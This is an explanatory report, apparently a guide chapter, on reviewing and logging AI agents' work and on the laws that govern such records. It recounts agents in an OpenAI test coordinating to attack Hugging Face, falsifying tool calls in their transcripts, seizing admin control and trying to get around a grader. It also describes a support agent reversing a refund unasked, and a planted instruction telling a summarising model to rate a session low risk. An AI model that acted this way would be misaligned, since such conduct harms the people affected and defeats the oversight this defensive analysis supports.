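Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 0 when two checkers agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09.$$

The paper suggests that the judge required everything the rule required and more. But going by the percentages, the rule rejected about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted. Either one of the checkers was often wrong or they measured different things, so a reviewer couldn't use one to confirm the other.

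### Why most flagged sessions can be harmless

Harmful sessions are probably rare, which makes risk ratings hard to use. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |
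| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The share of flagged sessions that are really harmful is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 200} \approx 4.3\%.$$

A reviewer who opened 20 flagged sessions at random would have about a 40% chance of finding nothing harmful, and might start to skim the rest. The classifier would still save a lot of work, because reviewing the flagged sessions at ten minutes each would take about 35 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for all 10,000.

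Reducing false alarms would help the reviewer much more than catching the last harmful session. If the classifier caught all ten, the harmful share of flagged sessions would rise only to 4.8%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless sessions, or about 20, the harmful share would rise to 31%. A company choosing a product should therefore ask for its rate of false alarms on ordinary sessions. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the one in the example.

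A random sample of 100 unflagged sessions has only about a 1% chance of including the missed session. The company could instead stage harmful sessions on a test system and count how many the classifier flags. If the classifier flagged all 30 of 30 staged sessions, the company could be fairly confident that it catches at least 90% of sessions like those, but the test wouldn't show how well it catches other kinds.

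### How a summary can mislead

Consider this invented summary of the agent's work on order 4471:

> Dana asked the support agent to fix a double refund on order 4471. The agent confirmed that one refund was a duplicate and corrected it. Risk: low.

It reads well and identifies the right order, but someone who relied on it would probably close the case.

| Problem | In this summary | How the shop could catch it |
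|---|---|---|
| Omission | nothing about the €39.00 or the missing approval | have a program check that the summary mentions every event that moved money |
| Invented purpose | Dana "asked the support agent to fix" the refund | compare the summary with her actual question |
| A claim presented as fact | the agent "confirmed" the duplicate | look up the event and see that it contains only the agent's own words |
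| Misjudged risk | "low" | raise the rating automatically whenever an agent moves money |

The low rating is an easy mistake for a model to make, because the agent used its own account, disguised nothing, and made one permitted call to a tool it was supposed to have. The reversal looks wrong only when compared with Dana's question.

The summarising model might also treat text in the recording as an instruction. Agents read customer messages, web pages and files that outsiders wrote, and some of that text ends up in the log. If one of those files contained an instruction to rate the session low risk, a vulnerable model might follow it. Teleport reports that models resisted most such attempts in the test it commissioned, but the shop shouldn't rely on the model alone. A fixed rule that reports every reversal would still work if a hidden instruction changed the model's summary.

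### Reading the record of 1,200 agents

The largest published example of this kind of review followed an incident in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents that were supposed to work separately began to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

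The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model behind most of the attack.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They worked in four steps:

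1. Programs sorted 1.2 million entries from the message board into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Agents had split most of the files into hundreds or thousands of entries.
2. The model went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to deceive people. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
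3. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports on what they found.
4. The researchers read parts of the transcripts and checked what they could.

The twelve searches used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers didn't have time to read all of it, and they used little or none of the results from some searches.

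**Checking for missing records.** The researchers started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether these were enough, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later estimated that the initial transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

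OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the researchers repeated the test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of another six. The shop could run a similar test by picking 100 reversals from the payments service's ledger and looking for the tool call behind each one.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. A proxy that records the time of every request would have saved them this work.

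The model made several errors in its analysis. It missed a large amount of data when it prepared one early figure, and another time it described nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second copy of the model review the case, the second copy suggested that the first account might have exaggerated the problem.

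The wording of a search also affected the results. An early search for deception missed agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The researchers found examples in follow-up analysis, then added a search for tampering, which found many more. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but nobody could have read that much material in six days.

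GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers didn't notice it lying to them during the analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI had far more material for its own investigation. According to its technical report, it reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of earlier runs and found that some kinds of cheating had become more common during training. OpenAI designed these searches after it knew what had happened, so they don't show that it could have found the same behaviour beforehand.

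Several questions remained open:

- **Were the records intact?** Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the researchers received.
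- **Did agents delete messages?** The researchers saw agents try and saw none succeed. But agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and OpenAI copied the message board a week later.
- **What happened outside the agreed period?** OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events up to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July. The researchers give it as 26 June, though nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or verify its report.

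### Checking an agent's reasons against events

The agents' written reasoning was very useful to the investigators. Agents often stated that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, which a list of commands wouldn't have shown. Even so, a reviewer should treat such reasoning as a claim that may be true but needs checking.

One reason is that an agent can be mistaken. Many of the agents were sure that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this check, which, according to the investigators, OpenAI had never put in place. The agents' reasoning was good evidence of what they expected, but it was wrong about the system.

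An agent may also fail to do what it says it will. In one trace in *TRAIL*, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. In the Hugging Face case, one agent wrote that it would keep its promise to run an experiment that could ruin its own task. The investigators quoted this statement but couldn't confirm that the agent had run the experiment.

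For order 4471, the reviewer can divide the agent's final message into claims and look for an event that supports each one. The ledger can confirm the reversal. The reviewer should record the timeout and the duplicate as unconfirmed, even if they sound plausible, unless the refund worker's log or the payment history supports them.

The same method works for findings about many sessions. *Insights Generator* (2026) instructed each system in its comparison to state how common each pattern was, cite at least three to five traces with direct quotations, and mark each finding as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A reviewer can check a finding reported this way in minutes, though it may still be wrong.

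### Review after, during and before an action

Reviewers see most of the accounts described so far only after the agent has finished, which limits how much harm a review can prevent.

| Time of review | What it can prevent | For order 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| After the session | the same harm in later sessions | the manager can pay the customer again and take away the agent's permission to reverse refunds |
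| During the session, through an alert | the agent's next steps | the reversal goes through, but a program could stop the agent from reversing another refund |
| Before the action, through approval | the action itself | a supervisor can refuse the reversal |

The support agent finished its work in 34 seconds. Teleport writes its summary only after the session ends, which is too late to stop anything. Even an immediate alert would probably reach a person after the agent had finished. A live alert can prevent harm in such a short session only if it triggers an automatic response, such as locking the agent's account, but automatic responses make false alarms more harmful.

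In a longer incident, people have time to act on an alert, but they have to recognise what it means. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a test in which agents were using a shared server as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop.
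- **5 July:** After the server failed, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and tightened its restrictions, then resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** A third alert led to a wider investigation. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped show that both companies were looking at the same incident.

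The first alert came two weeks before the break-in, and staff investigated it and correctly identified the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the board or understand its significance in early July. An alert should therefore come with a rule about who must see it and which findings require them to stop the agents.

Approval before an action is the only one of the three that could have prevented the €39.00 refund from being reversed. It works best if the proxy or the tool server holds the request until somebody answers, because then the agent can't skip the approval. The approver should see the proposed action and Dana's question. Someone who saw only "Reverse refund 88131 for €39.00?" might reasonably assume that Dana had asked for the reversal.

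A person can't approve hundreds of tool calls per task, so some products have a second model decide which ones need attention. In OpenAI's Codex, the auto-review feature checks tool calls that require extra permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. In a preliminary test on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. However, OpenAI was testing its own product on a case it already understood, and the result doesn't show how often auto-review would interrupt harmless work.

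Approval also covers one action at a time. An agent that looks up 500 customers may make 500 requests that any approver would accept, and the problem appears only when somebody reads them together. The shop's manager could search a month of records for reversals that followed a question rather than a request. If Dana's case were one of thirty, the shop would have good reason to require approval for every use of `reverse_refund`.

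## What do laws and standards require?

Whether a shop has to record its AI support agent's work, and whether anybody has to read the record, depends on the agent's purpose and the data it handles, because no single law covers the records of every AI agent. The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems with certain purposes. Older rules for payment cards, health records and US government systems apply to any use of the data or system, so they cover an agent's queries as well as a person's.

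### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, including choosing job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

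The shop's support agent fits neither list, so the Act wouldn't require a log of the reversal on order 4471. The same is probably true of most agents that write code, sort tickets or look up sales figures inside a company. If the shop used the same software to rank job applicants, the agent would be high-risk, even though it might send similar SQL through the same proxy.

A tool that reviews recordings could be high-risk even when the recorded agent isn't. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a company uses a model to rate its administrators' sessions and judges the administrators by those ratings, the Act might cover the rating system. A system that rates only agents' sessions would probably be exempt, unless the company also used the prompts in those sessions to judge employees.

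The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess AI systems.

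If an agent is already in use on the relevant date, the duties will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Operators often give an agent a new model or new tools, and either might count as a significant change. A hiring agent put into service early may therefore not stay exempt for long.

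The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an independent assessment body may examine, and being listed there doesn't make agents high-risk. According to the preamble, software intended only to assist users or automate a service isn't a safety component, which should keep many agents built into products outside Annex I.

### What a high-risk system has to log

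The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official online text of the Act's article on record-keeping, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. An annotated copy, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, sets out the three purposes these events must serve:

- recognising that the system may present a risk, or that somebody has substantially modified it
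- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own recruiters would be both.

Article 12 lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, concludes that the provider should choose what to record based on its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

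To serve the first purpose, an agent's log must contain more than a list of actions. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. To notice one in a hiring agent's log, a reviewer would need to know which model answered and which tools it had at the time. A proxy in front of the applicant database records neither, though it would show whether the agent had started to look up applicants' ages, which could be a sign of risk.

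Records from a proxy that the deployer adds may not count as the system's own logging, because Article 12 concerns what the system can record, and the Act's retention rules cover logs that the system generates automatically. Those records are useful extra evidence, but the provider still has to supply a system that can log. If the provider builds the proxy into the product, its records probably qualify. No court has tested this reading, since the duties don't apply yet.

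Parts of the record may also belong to other companies, such as the owner of a remote tool server. The European Parliament and Council require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply, so the provider could use it to obtain the server's logs. This rule doesn't cover tools that a supplier offers publicly under a free and open-source licence.

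### Keeping the logs and overseeing the system

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial-services law already requires.

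Six months may be too short for some uses. A rejected job applicant might complain after eight months, when the employer could already have lawfully deleted the evidence, unless it had decided that a hiring agent's logs should be kept longer. The duty also covers only logs "under their control". If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may control only a small part of the log and would have to ask the vendor for the rest.

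Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. Article 26 doesn't specify how often anyone should read the logs, but a deployer that never read them would have trouble meeting these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

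Reading a recording afterwards is therefore not enough to satisfy Article 14. A stop button wouldn't have helped with order 4471 either, because the agent finished in 34 seconds. The provider of a high-risk agent that works this fast would probably need to build in approvals before important actions, or strict limits on what the agent can do unattended.

The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have done this, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article recommends recording who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, who is told next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This advice is commentary, not law,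 but it addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had with its early alerts before the Hugging Face attack.

### Standards for AI logging are late

Technical standards could turn Article 12's general purposes into a list of log fields. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

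The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, which had reached formal comment and voting by national bodies in 2025. A draft gives no presumption of conformity, and neither does an ISO standard until the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. Companies should check the status of both before citing them in a contract or an audit.

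One control in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires event logging at least while the system is in use. The organisation decides when else to log and what the logs contain, so two certified companies could keep very different records of the same agent. The AI Act directs the Commission to write guidelines on applying the articles on logging, oversight and deployers' duties.

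### Rules that apply because of the data

A company whose agent handles card numbers or medical records may have to log what the agent does, even if the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to the company. The rules on card and medical data date from before AI agents were common, and they mostly don't distinguish between an agent and any other user.

**PCI DSS**, the payment card industry's security standard, binds companies through their contracts with banks and card brands. Requirement 10 of version 4.0.1 requires logs of, among other things, individual users' access to card data, administrators' actions, failed access attempts, changes to login credentials, and any pause in logging. Each entry must identify the user, the type of event, the time, the outcome, the origin, and the data or system affected. Companies must review the most important logs daily with automated tools and keep logs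 for 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately.

A proxy can produce entries with all of these fields, but it can't record an administrator who logs in at the server's own keyboard. A detailed recording can also violate Requirement 3 of the standard, which says companies must make card numbers unreadable wherever they store them and generally may not keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment. A proxy would break this rule if an agent's query returned full card numbers and the proxy saved them in readable form.

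**HIPAA**, the US health-privacy law, covers most hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle records for them. Its audit-controls rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. A related provision requires these organizations to regularly review audit logs and similar records. Neither lists the fields a log entry must contain or defines "regularly".

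Under HIPAA, organisations must keep required documentation, such as security policies, for six years. The rule doesn't plainly include every raw log entry, though a cautious hospital may keep them all for that long. The US health department proposed more detailed security rules in January 2025, so a hospital should check which version is in force.

**NIST SP 800-53** is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many other organisations adopt voluntarily. The controls most relevant to an agent's recordings are these:

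- AU-3 specifies the content of an audit record: what happened, when and where, the source of the event, its outcome, and the people or things involved.
- AU-6 requires the organisation to review and analyse the records for unusual activity, at intervals it chooses, and to report findings to people it has named.
- AU-9 requires protection for the records and for the logging tools. An agent that could reconfigure its proxy would violate it. For systems where a failure would do the most damage, additions to AU-9 require storage on a separate system and cryptographic protection of the records' integrity.
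- AU-14 covers session audit, the ability to record or view the content of a user's session. The organisation chooses the users and circumstances, and it has to consult lawyers.

AU-14 is the closest match to what a recording proxy does. NIST defines a user as a person or a process acting on a person's behalf, which appears to include an agent working for Dana. But AU-14 isn't in NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an agency could meet the standard set for its most sensitive systems without recording the content of any session.

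| Rule | What to record | How long to keep it | Who reviews it | Is a proxy recording enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | at least six months, with exceptions in other laws | the deployer monitors the system and appoints competent overseers; no set interval for reading logs | probably not, unless it is part of the AI system |
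| PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | access to card data, administrators' actions, failed attempts, changes to credentials and logging | 12 months | the company, daily for the most important logs, with automated tools | no, because it misses activity that bypasses the proxy |
| HIPAA audit controls | activity in systems with electronic health information | no explicit period for raw logs; six years for required documentation | the organisation, regularly | rarely, because somebody must also examine it and other routes may exist |
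| NIST AU-3, AU-6 and AU-9 | type, time, place, source, outcome and identities | a period the organisation sets under another control, AU-11 | people the organisation names, at intervals it sets | for AU-3, yes, for the events it carries; for AU-6 and AU-9, no |
| NIST AU-14 | the content of selected users' sessions | as above | nobody in particular | yes, for sessions that pass through it, if it captures their content |

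The Teleport event for the agent's refunds query contains almost everything AU-3 requires, including the type of event, the time, the database, the outcome and two account names. It would also need the address the connection came from. Logging every route to the data and getting somebody to review the entries are much harder than recording these fields, and buying a proxy doesn't accomplish either.

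### Does anyone have to write a readable account?

None of these rules plainly requires a natural-language account of what an agent did. Two provisions come fairly close.

AU-7, another NIST control, requires a way to reduce audit records and generate reports from them. NIST's explanation describes a summary that is more meaningful to analysts, but a table or chart could meet the requirement. AU-7 also requires that this process leave the original records and their time order unchanged, so a company can't replace its logs with a summary.

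Article 86 of the AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues cite in their discussion of agents, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the decision's "main elements". If a company rejected a job applicant with the help of a high-risk hiring agent, the applicant could request an explanation. The recruiter might write it by hand. It would cover only that decision and wouldn't have to describe the agent's queries.

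A log that nobody can understand seems to defeat the purpose of rules that require review. HIPAA requires organisations to examine activity as well as record it, and AU-6 requires analysis. Under Article 14, people must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and detect anomalies. Surapani and colleagues go further, arguing that people who delegate a task should be able to see how an agent used their authority and contest the result. Dana would struggle to do either from a log that showed only an SQL query and an HTTP request.

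The AI Act requires overseers to be competent and trained, and PCI DSS requires automated tools for log review because nobody could read all the entries. A trained analyst with a good search tool may be able to investigate a log that looks meaningless to a shop manager, so a company without a written summary hasn't necessarily broken any of these rules. A company is in a much weaker position if its own analysts can't work out from the logs what an agent changed, or for whom, because it can't carry out the review that the rules require.

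An organisation could test this by giving a trained reviewer the records of a few past sessions, with no other background information, and asking them to establish what the agent changed, who requested the work, and whether anyone approved it. If that took a day per session, the organisation could hardly claim to review its agents' work regularly.

An entry for the reversal could have every field on PCI DSS's list, showing that `support-agent-07` successfully reversed refund 88131 at 09:14:31 from a known address. Nothing in the entry would look wrong, because the list doesn't include what Dana had asked for. A summary based on the entry would be easy to read, but it wouldn't reveal the problem either.

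*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system-level logs alone don't meet Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. According to the paper, these logs usually record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures in such work come from confusion about roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody exercised.

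Order 4471 is a good example of such a failure, even though the agent isn't high-risk. But the paper's conclusion is probably too broad as a reading of the law. Article 12 requires logs to cover events relevant to its three purposes, and the provider's risk assessment determines which events those are. If an agent that acts on people's requests could do harm by misunderstanding them, the log should include the requests. A high-risk system that checks X-ray images without instructions from a user may not need to log anything similar.

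Summaries written by a language model can also undermine the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Overseers might trust them too much, and tests of such summaries have found missing facts and invented purposes. A company that uses summaries for oversight should be able to show that reviewers check some of them against the underlying events.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

International guidance for agents goes further than these rules. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes auditability among its ten principles. Bengio and colleagues define auditability as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. The Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", so it isn't legally binding like the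 AI Act.

The companion report divides the work as follows:

| Who | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|
| Developers of agents | logs of inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, plus a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployers | logging that suits the agent's use, protection that makes tampering evident, and alerts based on the logs |
| Whoever coordinates several agents | an audit trail that stays coherent across agents and organisations |

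For the support agent, reasoning would include how it divided the task, any plans it rejected, and how the log file it read affected its decision. A proxy in front of the target systems would record none of this, so the developer would have to log the model's text. The companion report itself cites Anthropic research that found models' written reasoning doesn't always match how they reached an answer.

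The report treats whether people can understand an agent's actions (legibility) as a separate principle from whether somebody can reconstruct them (auditability). It recommends that developers build interfaces that explain agents' plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps, "rather than simply listing their actions in opaque logs". One proposal it describes would combine a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and signs of whether the agent followed policy. This is much closer to a readable account than anything in PCI DSS or HIPAA.

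Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That may be the general direction, but it overstates what at least one law they cite requires. Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't require the records to be tamper-evident, so a company that wants a tamper-evident log for its agents can't assume that a product sold as compliant with Article 12 will provide one.

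They accept that people can't approve every action, and recommend that people make decisions at defined points instead. Singapore's own framework for agents suggests four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. A €39.00 reversal is small, and the shop can pay the customer again, so it might not meet any of the first three. The shop would then need to set its own limit to require approval.

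### How data-protection law limits the record

Most of these rules and recommendations favour more recording, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits it whenever the records relate to an identifiable person. For example, the record of order 4471 contains Dana's name and exact words, and the order number can be used to identify a customer.

Under the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. If the shop records prompts to investigate agents' mistakes, it can't freely use them later to find out which employees ask the fewest questions. The company must also collect only what the purpose requires. The shop will find it hard to justify recording every row an agent reads if row identifiers would be enough, and it may also need to redact some values.

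The company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for the recording. For a high-risk agent, the AI Act's duty to keep logs can provide one. The shop's agent isn't high-risk, so the shop can't rely on that duty. It can't rely on PCI DSS or HIPAA either, because the GDPR counts only legal obligations under EU or member-state law. PCI DSS is a contractual obligation, and HIPAA is American law. The shop would probably have to show that it has a legitimate interest in recording the agent and that Dana's and the customers' interests don't outweigh it. Detailed recording can therefore be harder to justify for an agent that isn't high-risk than for one that is.

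The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for logs, but companies may not keep personal data longer than they need it. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the two laws, describes the AI Act's six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. However, Article 26 of the AI Act makes an exception where other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep security logs for between six months and a year. Both the AI Act's six-month minimum and PCI DSS's 12 months fall within that range.

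Recording an agent can also mean monitoring the employees who use it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded a sales engineer's messages on a work account for about a week, including personal ones to his fiancée and brother, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to private life. Among other things, they hadn't established whether the employer had told him about the monitoring in advance or could have used a less intrusive method.

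People may write to an agent as casually as they write to a colleague, so the same questions apply to recorded prompts. The shop should tell Dana that it records her conversations with the agent, explain why, and restrict who can read them. Some countries require more. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

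Article 26 of the AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of these systems must use the provider's documentation when they carry out a data-protection impact assessment, a written analysis that the GDPR requires for processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale recording of employees' prompts may well require an assessment even if the agent isn't high-risk.

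A company can reconcile much of this by keeping different records for different periods. The shop might delete full recordings, including prompts and tool results, after 30 days, keep the event log for 12 months, and keep the records of an open case until it closes. But if the customer complained about order 4471 after two months, the reviewer would find the reversal but not Dana's question. To avoid that, the shop could keep the prompt for 12 months whenever an agent moves money and delete the rest of the recording after 30 days.
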